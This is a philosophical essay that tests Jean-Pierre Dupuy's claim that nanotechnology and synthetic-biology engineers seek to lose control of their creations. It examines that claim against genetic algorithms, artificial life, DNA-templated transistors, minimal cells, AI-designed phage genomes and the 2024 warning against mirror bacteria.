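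Havelange also objected that Dupuy treated formal models as if they were the real thing, and so left out the matter that living systems are made of. The objection applies especially to nanotechnology. The field works with atoms and molecules, but the theory Dupuy proposed as its origin leaves them out. In the Illinois lectures, von Neumann declined to use single atoms or molecules as his parts because he would then have got lost in questions of chemistry. He said that by starting from ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half.

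Dupuy and Grinbaum blur the same distinction when they illustrate von Neumann's point with a 2003 remark from The Economist. The magazine wrote that nanoscale objects behave unpredictably, so engineers would not know how to make nanomachines until they started building them. That uncertainty comes from unfamiliar materials, and experiments can reduce it. Von Neumann was concerned with systems that remain hard to describe even when every part behaves as expected. Dupuy and Grinbaum do concede that most existing nanotechnology consists of new materials and has nothing to do with complexity.

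Dupuy could have made a better case from a part of the lecture that he does not use. Von Neumann asked why a vacuum tube takes up about a billion times as much space as a nerve cell. He traced the difference to the gap across which each controls its signal, about a millimetre in the tube and a thousandth of a millimetre in the cell. He thought engineers could not shrink the gap much further because their materials were inferior to nature's. A damaged cell membrane usually repairs itself, whereas two pieces of metal that touch may fuse permanently. Nanotechnologists later took up recognisably the same problem and were interested in borrowing from living cells, but von Neumann wanted smaller parts so that larger machines would be reliable.

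Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine also has a documented connection to nanotechnology. Drexler's replicator, with its assemblers and its tape of instructions, closely resembles it, and Drexler's collaborator Ralph Merkle discussed von Neumann's design in a 1992 article on self-replication and molecular manufacturing. But Dupuy said his argument did not need such replicators, and their designers wanted them to follow instructions exactly.

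## Do engineers of self-organizing systems seek to lose control?

Von Neumann never said that engineers would welcome their ignorance, so Dupuy had to make that case himself. He stated the claim in six texts, from his article of February 2004 to Metanexus' *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, an essay he wrote in about 2008. The wording changed as he went along:

- February 2004: technoscience "vise précisément à la non-maîtrise" (aims precisely at non-mastery), wrote Dupuy in the *Annales des Mines*.
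- November 2004: engineers will measure their success "au moins autant" (at least as much) by surprise as by whether the product meets its specification, according to the report by Dupuy and Roure.
- 2005: for the nanotechnologists of the future, setting off processes they cannot control will be "an inevitable temptation, not to say a task or a duty", according to Dupuy and Grinbaum. People will lose command of their creations "by design". The lecture at Innsbruck that November has the same two phrases.
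- 2006: in the French essay, "by design" becomes "à dessein".
- About 2008: design now means "non-mastery and out-of-controlness".

The two versions from 2004 differ more than they seem to. In February, Dupuy said that surprise would count for *more* than the specification. The wording in the official report is "at least as much", and the passage leaves out both non-mastery and the sorcerer's apprentice who acts on purpose. Hardly anyone would dispute this milder version. A chemist looking for a new drug, for example, hopes to be surprised but also has requirements that the drug must meet.

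In English, "by design" can mean "deliberately" or "through the activity of designing". An engineer who designs something too complicated to manage has lost control by design only in the second sense, because the loss was a mistake. The French phrase means only "deliberately", and the later essay confirms this reading.

It is also unclear who loses control. Dupuy and Grinbaum say that "Man" will, which covers both the engineers who make the choice and the public who live with the result. The public can lose control of a technology that its engineers still control. That would be grounds for a serious complaint about power, but it would not show that the engineers were aiming at non-mastery.

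### The argument step by step

Dupuy never sets the argument out in order. One can put it together from two ideas that recur in most of these texts, one about life and one about surprise:

1. The engineers of NBIC convergence ultimately want to make life.
2. The essential capacity of life is to create things that are radically new.
3. Anyone who wants to make life must want to reproduce its essential capacity.
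4. Nobody can specify something radically new in advance.
5. These engineers will therefore measure their success by how much their creations surprise them.
6. Anyone who measures success by surprise is aiming at non-mastery.

At Innsbruck, Dupuy admitted that few researchers say they want to make life from scratch. He named a research centre and a company in Venice as exceptions, and had "no doubt" that the same metaphysics drove the others. There is again a gap between the dream he describes and the work done in laboratories. Even if all the researchers did want to make life, the rest of his argument would still need strengthening.

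Dupuy described life's essential capacity in 2004 as the capacity to create the radically new, and in 2005 as the capacity "to complexify". An acorn grows into something far more complex than itself, but the result is predictably an oak. The novelty Dupuy's argument depends on comes from evolution, which takes a population and many generations. A brewer who keeps a strain of yeast going for years wants it to stay unchanged. Someone could make a useful living cell while hoping that it never produced anything new.

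The third step is doubtful for a different reason. People who want a thing don't necessarily want everything essential to it. A family that buys a guard dog has to feed it, but doesn't buy it in order to have something to feed. Likewise, the makers of a living cell might see its ability to evolve as an unavoidable nuisance.

The fourth step is true in the sense that an engineer who could describe an invention completely would already have invented it. But engineers can often describe the problem the invention has to solve, and then test whether each candidate solves it.

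That matters for the fifth step, because engineers cannot judge success by surprise alone. A bridge's collapse can surprise its builder too. Engineers need another standard to tell good surprises from bad ones, and once they have one, they keep some control over the outcome. Whether they are still aiming at non-mastery depends on what mastery includes.

### Four kinds of control

An engineer in full control of a system could specify what it should do, predict what it will do, explain why it does it, and stop or correct it. People often have some of these abilities without the others. Doctors could predict the effects of aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it worked. Oceanographers can predict and explain the tides but cannot stop them. Nobody can predict which numbers a lottery machine will draw, although its makers specified what it does, can explain how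 it works and can switch it off.

The lottery machine is an awkward case for Dupuy because its makers aim at unpredictability. If they could predict the draw, the machine would be defective. They deliberately give up prediction, but they use the other kinds of control to make sure that nobody can predict the draw, by weighing the balls and locking the machine away.

The non-mastery Dupuy describes is mostly an inability to specify or predict what a system will do. In 2006 he added an inability to explain it. But readers will naturally take his and Grinbaum's phrase "processes upon which they have no control" to include an inability to stop the processes, and stopping a process is the kind of control that matters most if it is dangerous.

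### A genetic algorithm with five items

Dupuy's most concrete example is the genetic algorithm, which he describes in his 2006 essay as a primitive "soup" of computer programs in which the best performers reproduce more. He says that the resulting programs perform very well, because they were selected for performance, but that nobody can understand why they do.

A small genetic algorithm shows what the programmer gives up. Suppose a hiker's pack holds 10 kg, and the hiker scores each item by its usefulness.

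| Item | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 2 kg | 3 |
| Stove | 5 kg | 9 |
| Rope | 3 kg | 5 |
| Food | 5 kg | 9 |
| Tent | 6 kg | 12 |

Five digits describe a pack, in the order of the table, with 1 for an item the hiker takes and 0 for one left at home. The score is the total number of points, or zero if the pack weighs more than 10 kg. The computer starts with four random packs:

```
01100   stove, rope     8 kg   14 points
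10010   camera, food    7 kg   12 points
10100   camera, rope    5 kg    8 points
01001   stove, tent    11 kg    0 points
```

The program keeps the best two, cuts each after the second digit and swaps the ends. From 01|100 and 10|010 it gets 01010 and 10100. The first is the stove and food, which weigh exactly 10 kg and score 18 points. The second is the camera and rope again, which score 8.

The program also occasionally changes a random digit to try items neither parent had. If it added the tent to the stove and food, the pack would weigh 16 kg, score zero and leave no descendants. There are only 32 possible packs, so a reader can check that 18 is the highest score.

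No pack with the tent in it scores more than 17, even though the tent has the most points, both in total and per kilogram, and most people would pack it first.

The programmer specified the goal by choosing the points and the weight limit, but this control is only as good as the scoring. A hiker whose pack scores well may still end up sleeping in the rain and wish the points had been different.

The programmer could not have predicted the winning pack without running the program or solving the problem some other way. The programmer could still predict that any pack scoring above zero would weigh 10 kg or less, and that the top score would never fall, because the program always keeps its best pack.

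The result is easy to explain here, because the stove and food fill the pack exactly, while the best pack with a tent leaves a kilogram unused. Dupuy is right that explaining a result can be much harder. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to evolve a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could tell a high tone from a low one. Some cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he disabled them. He and a colleague later had to study the circuit at length to explain part of how it worked.

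Anyone running the hiker's program can stop it with one keystroke, or change the points and run it again if they dislike the result. Its output is a row of digits, which has no effect until somebody uses it to pack a bag. Thompson also chose his circuit's task and could switch off the chip.

The makers of a genetic algorithm give up some ability to predict its results, and sometimes to explain them, but they still set the goal and can turn the algorithm off. They also choose among results by score, so they would use the highest-scoring design even if it looked exactly as everyone had expected. This fits Dupuy's own description, in which the programs that perform best are the ones that reproduce. He doesn't mention anyone rewarding a program for being surprising.

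### Wanting surprises and wanting an off switch

Artificial life fits Dupuy's claim better, because there the programmer may set no task. In 1990 the biologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. He let it multiply, with occasional copying errors, in a system he called Tierra. Parasites soon appeared. These were shorter programs that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' copying instructions. Then programs appeared that the parasites could not exploit. Ray had specified none of this and was delighted by it. But to keep his creatures from spreading to other machines, he ran everything on a simulated computer whose instructions a real one could not execute.

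Ray wanted surprises, but he also made sure he could stop whatever surprised him. Dupuy calls the new engineer an explorer, but explorers can hope to discover something unknown without wanting to lose control. He also writes that these engineers try to work out how a system's structure relates to its functions, which is an attempt to regain explanation and prediction. In Dupuy's favourite tale, Jeremiah is astonished by what the golem tells him but can still unmake it.

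Foreseeing a result is also different from aiming at it. A doctor who prescribes chemotherapy knows that the patient will probably lose their hair, but isn't trying to cause this and would be pleased if it didn't happen. If somebody had offered Thompson an equally good circuit with a full explanation of how it worked, he would presumably have taken it, as most engineers would. For them, not understanding the design is a drawback they accept to get the result. Ray might have turned down a complete list of everything his creatures would do, as a reader might not want to know how a novel ends, but it is hard to imagine him refusing a way to stop them.

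Dupuy's best evidence that anyone wants more than this is a remark by Kevin Kelly, which he quotes in the Metanexus essay. Kelly said that "the power of a technology is proportional to its inherent out-of-controlness", and that a technology people cannot worry about is not revolutionary enough. This comes very close to supporting Dupuy's claim, but Kelly immediately explains "out-of-controlness" as an ability to surprise and to generate new things, which Ray's creatures had inside their simulated computer. Dupuy also mistakenly calls Kelly an applied physicist. Kelly is a writer and was the founding executive editor of Wired, the magazine that published Joy's warning. His remark shows that an influential admirer of technology liked the idea of losing control, but it is weaker evidence about the people who build things.

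### What Dupuy could answer

Dupuy could reply that the comparison with chemotherapy is unfair. Hair loss doesn't help cure the patient, whereas a genetic algorithm works because nobody steers it towards the expected answer. People intend the means they choose as well as their ends. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life intends the amputation, however reluctantly. Likewise, engineers who use self-organization intend to give up specifying and predicting the solution, even if they would like to understand it afterwards.

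This reply shows that engineers give up some control deliberately, and that Dupuy had noticed something that critics of careless engineers miss. It does not show that they also seek to give up the ability to stop the system, because a search doesn't need to be unstoppable to work.

To get that far, Dupuy could point out that safety can reduce performance. If the hiker insists on a tent, the best possible score falls from 18 to 17. Any rule that keeps a system within known limits excludes some results, and the best one may be among them. Competing companies or armies therefore have a reason to loosen the rules. Each might give up a little control for a little more performance, until they had a system that nobody could stop.

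This explains how people who want surprises could lose the ability to stop what they make, which Dupuy's own argument never does. But it no longer supports his central claim, because none of these people wants an unstoppable system. They drift into danger under competitive pressure, which makes them much closer to the careless sorcerer's apprentice whom Dupuy wanted to replace.

Dupuy's worry is also much more reasonable when a system keeps changing while people use it. A genetic algorithm has usually finished before anyone uses its result, so engineers can test a fixed design and discard it if it is no good. A living organism keeps reproducing and mutating after its release, so no test can cover everything its descendants will do, and there may be no way to recall them.

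### Arendt on acting into nature

Dupuy took his account of such irreversible processes from Arendt's *The Human Condition*, which distinguishes making from acting. A carpenter making a table follows a plan, stops when the table is finished, and can break it up if it turns out badly. Acting means starting something new among other people, such as a revolt. Those people respond in their own ways, so whoever began it can neither foresee the outcome nor undo it. Arendt thought philosophers had long disliked this uncertainty and had tried to treat human affairs as if people could make them to a plan.

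She thought the attempt unexpectedly led people to direct their capacity for starting new things at nature. They had once been content to observe it. Then they set up experiments that provoked natural processes, and finally they started processes that would never happen on earth without them. She called this acting "into nature", and said that the natural sciences had become sciences of potentially irreversible "processes of no return". She illustrated this with the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun's remark in December 1957 that he was doing basic research when he did not know what he was doing.

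Dupuy and Grinbaum quote this passage at length and say that it applies "perfectly well" to NBIC convergence. It supports part of their case by explaining how people can gain power over nature while losing control of the consequences. But in Arendt's account nobody wants that loss. It results from an attempt to get rid of uncertainty, whereas Dupuy's argument requires engineers who seek uncertainty. Even von Braun admitted only that he didn't know what he was doing, and he may well have hoped to find out.

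Another part of Arendt's book would have served Dupuy better. She thought people have two remedies for the hazards of acting. They make promises, which give them something to rely on in an uncertain future, and they forgive one another for what they cannot undo. Neither remedy works on natural processes. People cannot exchange promises with a virus, and forgiving the person who released it does not undo the release. This supports Dupuy's fear of processes that people cannot stop, and it does not assume that anyone wants such processes.

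### The quarrel over mastery

Arendt's distinction also helps explain Dupuy's scorn for philosophers who call for a "mastery of mastery". He doesn't name them, though Michel Serres had asked in the early 1990s how people could master their own mastery. Such philosophers want engineers to command nature and society to command the engineers. Dupuy objects that this assumes engineers do command nature. If engineers start processes instead of making objects to a plan, they have no mastery for society to take charge of.

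The objection fails because the engineers have not given up every kind of control. Ray could not control what evolved in Tierra, but he could control the simulated computer it evolved in. A government can likewise decide what may leave a laboratory without knowing what every experiment will produce. Dupuy's own remedy also looks much like mastery of mastery. At Innsbruck he said that a free society rests on self-limitation, and recalled that Rousseau and Kant had defined freedom as obeying a law one gives oneself. The official report is also gentler on the philosophers. The criticism in February 2004 was that they had "understood nothing", but by November it was only that one might think they had missed the essential point.

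Other critics of the same projects saw a desire for more control. Larrère's *Ethics and Nanotechnology* (2010) discussed Dupuy and the American philosopher Michael Sandel together as critics of a "Promethean aspiration to remake nature". Sandel thought the trouble with human enhancement was "the drive to mastery", which sounds like the opposite of Dupuy's diagnosis.

Dupuy partly agreed with Sandel. In the article where he says engineers are aiming at non-mastery, he also says that people can hope to manipulate an artificial nature at will and make it according to their desires. A year later, he and Grinbaum wrote that people were taking "more and more control of living materials".

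By about 2008 Dupuy had located this contradiction in the field itself. In his account, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave cybernetics its name, stood for control and design, while von Neumann stood for complexity and self-organization. Cyberneticians never reconciled the two, so they never worked out how to design a machine that would organize itself, and nanotechnology inherited the problem. Dupuy was partly answering the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who had regarded cybernetics as the height of the human ambition to master the world. Dupuy (2018) still argued in *Cybernetics is an antihumanism* that cybernetics had done much to undermine that ambition.

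France's national ethics committee, the CCNE (2024, the English version of a 2007 opinion), also noticed these two tendencies. It describes "two apparently contradictory approaches" that exist side by side. One is to rearrange matter atom by atom according to a precise plan, and the other relies on the emergence of the unpredictable. Control is also part of a short verse in the NSF report that Dupuy takes as the creed of the whole movement. In it, the cognitive scientists think of something, the nanotechnologists build it, the biologists put it to use, and "the IT people can monitor and control it".

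Dupuy's evidence therefore fits a more modest claim better than his own. Engineers of self-organizing systems want a machine that finds solutions they would not have thought of and still serves their purposes. They may be unable to have both, but if they lose control in the attempt, it is not because they sought to.

### Are people free to stop?

Dupuy is unclear on whether engineers could refuse to set off uncontrollable processes. In the Innsbruck lecture he calls the temptation to do so "inevitable". A few pages later he says that he does not advocate any form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own necessity whatever people want, and that "we will always keep the liberty to set limits to ourselves". The French government report has the same tension. It calls the development of nanotechnology inevitable, then says that a democratic society can have an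 ethics only if it has procedures, freely accepted by all its citizens, for limiting what may be made.

The two statements from Innsbruck can both be true, since people often resist inevitable temptations. A recovering alcoholic will certainly want a drink at some point but may not have one. The words "a task or a duty" are harder to explain this way. Dupuy probably means that engineers would feel obliged to set such processes off. If evolution has only tinkered, and only new technology can deal with disease or pollution, then holding back seems irresponsible. But an engineer can reject that reasoning, as Dupuy does.

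He also suggests that once people cross "some critical thresholds", everything happens as if they were the puppets of their own creations. On this reading, people are free to set limits only before they cross the thresholds. Dupuy gives no way to find the thresholds in advance, which makes this advice hard to apply.

His example is again the atomic bomb, whose lesson he sums up as "possessing the bomb meant using it", citing the historian Barton Bernstein. This may be true of 1945, when the United States was fighting a total war and nobody could retaliate in kind. But several other countries have built the bomb since, and none has used it in war. Dupuy could answer that deterrence depends on the weapons existing, whatever their owners intend, so the restraint was never really a choice. Even so, having the bomb did not determine what its owners would do with it.

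In gene splicing, a field closer to Dupuy's subject, scientists who were excited by a new technique and competing with one another still paused some experiments and then continued under restrictions. In 1974 leading American biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, and laboratories generally did so until the Asilomar conference in 1975. The American government turned the conference's recommendations into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them as the work proved safer than people had feared, but they went on governing publicly funded laboratories for decades. This record is more encouraging than Dupuy's account in the Metanexus essay, which says that the Asilomar rules fell to pieces within a few years because technological advance and the greed of the market would not tolerate any limit.

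Finally, Dupuy may have intended "inevitable" as a piece of enlightened doomsaying rather than an ordinary forecast. He could then believe that engineers are free to refuse the temptation even while announcing that they will give in, because the announcement is supposed to help them refuse. He doesn't say he is using the word this way. If he is, his position is consistent, but "inevitable" is then a warning and gives no evidence of how often engineers will give in.

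## Does the practice of nanotechnology and synthetic biology bear the claim out?

Dupuy wrote a great deal about what engineers would want but rarely examined what they were building. Laboratories have since produced more than twenty years of work to compare with his claim. In a given project, surprise may be an aim, which researchers would be disappointed not to achieve, a drawback they accept because the method works, or a fault they try to remove. Dupuy's claim depends on finding projects where surprise is an aim.

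### Three kinds of machine

Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet noticed that nanotechnologists called all sorts of molecules "machines" without saying what they meant. They distinguished three meanings:

| Machine | How the designer works | What the designer controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cartesian, after Descartes | Gives each part one task and fits the parts together | Everything, in principle |
| Complex, after von Neumann | Builds a structure of interacting parts, then runs it to learn what it does | Very little |
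| Concrete, after the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon | Makes the surroundings part of how the machine works | Its behaviour in those surroundings |

Simondon's example of a concrete machine was an electric generator small enough to sit inside a water pipe. In open air it would overheat and explode. Its inventor enclosed it in oil and put it in the pipe, where the water both drives the turbine and carries away the heat. The oil lubricates the generator, passes heat to the casing and keeps the water out. The faster the turbine spins, the better the cooling. The inventor could not have derived this design from any general principle, but once it exists, the inventor has better control of it than of a conventional machine.

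Dupuy's claim fits only the complex machine. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet accepted his description of it, including the idea that such a machine by its nature escapes its inventor's control, but they found almost no examples in the scientific literature. A typical nanomachine was the "molecular wheelbarrow" from the French physicist Christian Joachim's group, which defined a molecular machine as a "molecule responding to the orders of its operator". The wheelbarrow didn't move as its designers had predicted, partly because the molecule bent. Bensaude-Vincent and Guchet thought the reasons for this failure were probably the most interesting result. The group learned something from the failure, but it was still a fault in the wheelbarrow.

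The one possible exception was another of Joachim's projects, a computing molecule with no separate parts, but they thought it was too early to classify. They called most of the other machines "old wine in new flasks". They had chosen the examples themselves, so their survey cannot prove that nobody was building complex machines. But they had looked for such machines, and Dupuy had commented on an earlier version of the article. They worried more that many small, well-understood devices might interact with the environment in ways that led to an unintended loss of control.

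### Self-assembly and self-organization

Self-organization matters more to Dupuy than self-assembly, but scientists disagreed about how to distinguish the two. Bensaude-Vincent (2006), in *Self-Assembly, Self-Organization*, compared several of their definitions. Jones, a physicist, wanted to keep "self-assembly" for systems that settle into equilibrium and stop. For instance, molecules with one end that attracts water and one that repels it form a stable structure in water. Self-organizing systems, such as the regular currents that appear in a liquid heated from below, need a constant supply of energy. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart instead stressed that self-assembly works best under fixed conditions, whereas an embryo can reach a different final state when its conditions change.

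On both accounts, self-assembly suits an engineer who wants the same result every time. The open-endedness Dupuy had in mind belongs to self-organization, which few nanotechnologists seem to have studied. Bensaude-Vincent cites a count by Sabine Maasen and Mario Kaiser, who found 86 papers mentioning self-assembly in 1990 and 5,741 in 2005. Of the 2005 papers, 176, or about 3 per cent, dealt with self-organization. The true share may be higher, because some chemists used the two terms interchangeably.

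Bensaude-Vincent also sorted the research by strategy. In *hybridization*, engineers use a component from living things, such as DNA, in a device, which requires strict control. In *biomimetics*, they imitate how living things work. The French chemist Jean-Marie Lehn, for example, mixed molecules that could combine in many ways and let them interact until some fitted together. Chemists who work like this don't claim to control every step. She says that they "have to be prepared for unexpected results", and for them such surprises are a drawback of the method.

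She came closest to agreeing with Dupuy when discussing *integration*, a programme led by the American engineer Carlo Montemagno, who wanted to combine living and artificial components into systems with "emergent properties". She wrote that this approach "explicitly aims at losing control", and she cited Dupuy on the unpredictability its designers would have to manage.

Her own description of the programme doesn't support such a strong statement. Montemagno planned to build artificial membranes that would respond to signals as neurons do, and to connect them so that they could recognise patterns quickly and precisely from incomplete data, which is a specified task. An emergent property is one that the parts lack individually, but a designer can still intend it. No single part of an aeroplane can fly, for example, but its designers intend the whole to fly. Bensaude-Vincent herself remarked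 that Montemagno was trying to design a complex machine on the model of a Cartesian one.

She saw no real danger of machines running amok. She suggested that a designer of self-assembling systems is like a ship's pilot, who negotiates with nature and knows that every voyage is risky. The comparison counts against Dupuy, because a pilot still wants to reach a particular port even though he cannot control the sea.

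### A transistor built on DNA

Dupuy's own example, the DNA transistor of 2003, came from the Technion, a university in Haifa. In *DNA-Templated Carbon Nanotube Field-Effect Transistor*, Keren, Berman and colleagues (2003) combined DNA with a carbon nanotube. The nanotube conducts electricity very well but can't attach itself at a chosen place in a circuit. DNA doesn't conduct, but it binds selectively to matching sequences.

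Kalaugher (2003), in *DNA self-assembles nanotube transistor*, describes how the team put them together:

1. The researchers coated short strands of DNA with RecA, a protein that bacteria use when they recombine their genes.
2. Each coated strand bound to a long DNA molecule at the place where the two sequences matched. By choosing the sequence, the researchers chose where the transistor would be.
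3. They coated the nanotubes with another protein, which made them attach at the same place.
4. They stretched the DNA out on a silicon wafer and covered it with gold. The RecA kept the gold off the chosen stretch, leaving two gold wires with a gap between them.
5. Each nanotube was longer than the gap, so the gold covered its ends and connected it to the wires.

A voltage applied to the wafer could then switch the current through the nanotube on and off.

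The researchers had specified the position, the connections and the function. They had not arranged for the nanotube to lie parallel to the DNA, which it had to do to reach both wires. It did so because the nanotube and the DNA were both stiff rods. Erez Braun, who led the work, called this one of the points "where nature smiles upon you", according to HUM-MOLGEN's *DNA Used to Create Self-Assembling Nano Transistor* (2003). He was pleased because the lucky alignment gave him the device he had planned.

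The team made 45 devices. Fourteen worked as transistors, and another ten conducted but could not be switched, probably because they contained the wrong type of nanotube. The other 21 did neither. If Braun had measured success by surprise, the 31 failures would have interested him at least as much as the 14 transistors.

Later researchers in this field also wanted more precision and treated surprise as a fault. A review, *Bottom-Up Fabrication of DNA-Templated Electronic Nanomaterials and Their Characterization*, describes an early attempt to attach nanotubes to folded DNA that succeeded only 1 to 3 per cent of the time. Another group made positioning about five times as efficient and kept the nanotubes within ten degrees of parallel, because misaligned ones could make a circuit compute the wrong answer.

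### Can a business be built on surprises?

Nordmann (2008), in *Technology Naturalized*, put the conflict between surprise and control in commercial terms. He cited the insurer Swiss Re's remark that a company cannot very well rely on surprising new properties if it wants a dependable technology. He also quoted Dupuy's passage on tipping points, in which Dupuy said that no engineer could build a system whose warning signs come too late "without being immediately fired from his job". This fits badly with Dupuy's main claim, because it implies that employers punish the most dangerous kind of non-mastery.

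Nordmann accepted the objection that any successful technical system has to pass tests of robustness. He replied that he and Dupuy were pointing out that a technology based on surprise is ultimately untenable. This changes the claim, because Dupuy had predicted that engineers would aim at non-mastery, while Nordmann's reply implies that they would fail if they did.

Nordmann was more concerned about the people who live with a technology than about those who make it. A passenger who doesn't know how a tram works can still see whether it is running and get off. But people can't switch off a genetic modification that may go on acting in the environment, or a sensor too small to see, and they can't tell whether it is working or broken. This is true even if engineers used conventional methods of control to make it. Nordmann wanted engineers to design ways of tracking and containing such devices,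 whatever they were aiming at when they made them.

### An artificial liver

Tissue engineering is a better test than electronics, because its engineers actually rely on self-organization. In *Nanotechnology and Bioartificial Liver Engineering*, Guchet and Legallais (2019) trace attempts to replace a failing liver. The designers of the first devices, in the 1950s, picked one function, removing toxins from the blood, and used a version of kidney dialysis to perform it. But the liver also makes proteins, stores substances and transforms them, and nobody knows all its functions. Engineers on recent projects therefore try to reproduce the liver's structure and expect the functions to follow.

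The French project iLite is an example of the reversal that Dupuy called bottom-up design. Its researchers put immature liver cells into small gel beads, where the cells are meant to arrange themselves into spheres as they mature. The researchers control the chemical and physical environment but leave part of the construction to the cells, because nobody knows how the body builds a liver.

The researchers still have a definite purpose, which is to build a device that works outside the body and keeps a patient with sudden liver failure from falling into a coma until a transplant is available. When the gel beads unexpectedly broke down in early tests, the researchers had a problem to solve. The cell line they were using organized itself well, but regulations barred its use on patients, so even a success would have meant starting again with other cells. They accepted self-organization as a means,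 along with some unpredictability, but treated the surprises they actually got as faults.

Guchet and Legallais contrast this work with the NBIC programme, which they accuse of hubris. Like Sandel, they see in it a desire for limitless mastery, the opposite of what Dupuy saw. They defend a prudent and caring kind of engineering, in which engineers consider what suits the cells, the doctors and the patients. Legallais works in the field herself, so their account may be flattering, and difficult cells and strict regulators forced much of the modesty on the engineers. Still, their example shows that engineers can start with a structure they don't fully understand without wanting it to escape their control.

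### Standard parts for living cells

Synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed DNA, grew up in the years when Dupuy was writing. Its founders wanted living things to be less surprising, even though theirs was the field most likely to attract engineers who hoped to be surprised by life. They set up a Registry of Standard Biological Parts, which reflects a Cartesian ideal. It was a catalogue of DNA sequences that engineers could combine like electronic components, each doing the same thing wherever anyone used it.

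Bensaude-Vincent predicted that the programme would have trouble with the collective behaviour of its parts, and she had an early example. A team at Berkeley gave bacteria an artificial way to communicate by joining together. The bacteria joined so readily that they formed huge clumps, which the researchers struggled to separate.

Her prediction was largely right, but engineers responded by trying to regain control. In 2000 Michael Elowitz and Stanislas Leibler built a genetic clock, a loop of three genes that made bacteria glow at intervals. Only about 40 per cent of the cells kept a rhythm, and the rhythm was irregular. In 2016 a group at Harvard removed several sources of noise, and its bacteria kept time for many generations. The same year, a team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published Cello, a program that turns a description of the wanted behaviour into a DNA sequence.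 Of the 60 circuits the team built with it, 45 gave the right output under every condition tested. In Dupuy's terms, Cello is a tool for top-down design. Engineers in the field treated unpredictable behaviour as a fault and measured their progress by how much of it they had removed.

Many biologists do use evolution instead of calculation. Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for improving enzymes through repeated rounds of random mutation, keeping the best variants each time. But she chose the variants for their performance, as the programmer of a genetic algorithm does, and not understanding every improvement was a drawback.

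### Minimal cells and cells from scratch

Some researchers do want to be surprised. At the J. Craig Venter Institute, scientists set out to strip a bacterium of every gene it could do without, hoping to learn what life requires. Their first designs, based on what biologists already knew, produced no living cell. In 2016 they succeeded with 473 genes, but did not know what 149 of them did. The failures set back the engineering, but the project was partly meant to expose such gaps in knowledge. The team then worked to fill them, and by 2021 it had identified seven genes that the cell needed to divide normally.

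A group at Indiana University let a minimal cell evolve. Removing so many genes had reduced the cell's fitness, its ability to compete and reproduce, by more than half. The group reported in 2023 that the evolving cells had regained the lost fitness over about 2,000 generations. Nobody had designed the mutations responsible, and the experiment was worth running only because nobody knew them beforehand.

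Other laboratories start from lifeless molecules and try to assemble a cell, which is "bottom-up" in the nanotechnologists' sense. In 2024 a team led by Christophe Danelon reported a piece of DNA, enclosed in tiny fatty bubbles, that carried the instructions for copying itself. Within ten rounds the DNA had accumulated mutations that helped it compete. The team wanted to be surprised, and it was trying to reproduce evolution because it considered evolution a mark of life, so the work fits the argument about making life that Dupuy never quite set out.

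But these researchers gave up only some kinds of control. They did not specify the mutations and could not predict them in detail, but they tried to explain them afterwards. The DNA in Danelon's experiment also depended on purified ingredients supplied by the team, who could stop the process by withholding them. Ray had kept the same kind of control over his digital creatures.

### Genomes written with AI

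A striking recent case involves phages, viruses that infect bacteria. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used two AI models called Evo to design phage genomes. The models learn patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. The template was phiX174, a small phage that infects the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A whole genome is harder to design than a single protein because its genes have to work together. McCarty points out in *AI-Designed Phages* that when Evo 2 first appeared, its designs for larger genomes existed only on a computer.

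The team generated thousands of sequences, filtered them by computer and chose nearly 300. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers assembled 285, and 16 of those produced working phages. Some of these beat phiX174 in direct competition. A mixture of them also killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage, which might eventually help doctors treat infections.

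The researchers had specified which bacterium the phages should infect and which natural phage they should resemble, but not the sequences, and they could not predict which sequences would work. One of the phages turned out to use a packaging protein from a distant branch of evolution, which the team confirmed by examining its structure under an electron microscope. Surprise was partly an aim, because the researchers wanted phages that nature had not produced. The first version of their paper, from September 2025, was titled *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*. The title no longer included "novel" when *Science* published the paper in August 2026.

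In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with a background in phage research, argued that the claim of novelty was mistaken. The post compared the method to training a model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then prompting it with the opening of that poem. The result would show that the model can reproduce the *Ancient Mariner*, not that it can write poetry. If this is right, the designs were less surprising than the team had hoped. The dispute supports Dupuy on one point, since biologists do take credit for novelty and critics do fault them for lacking it. But the researchers kept a phage only if it infected the intended bacterium, and they rejected the other 269 designs regardless of novelty.

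The failures also limit the method for now. CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service, notes that longer genomes will require researchers to build and test far more designs, and that this work grows much faster than the cost of computing.

A phage copies itself, so this technology has the property that Joy feared and Dupuy's argument leaves out. Evo's developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data to limit what the models could produce. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University thought voluntary safeguards were not enough and, in a commentary published with the study, called for a legal requirement to screen orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. The blogger wanted researchers to stop this line of work altogether.

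### The warning about mirror bacteria

In one case, scientists did decide to stop. Many of life's molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and organisms use only one of the two. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, which might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Some synthetic biologists hoped to eventually build a whole bacterium out of mirror-image molecules.

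In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science against making mirror-image bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it might spread uncontrollably through people, animals and plants. The scientists thought that making one was probably at least a decade away. They recommended that researchers give up the goal and that funders not support it unless strong evidence emerged that it was safe. They wanted work on mirror-image drugs to continue.

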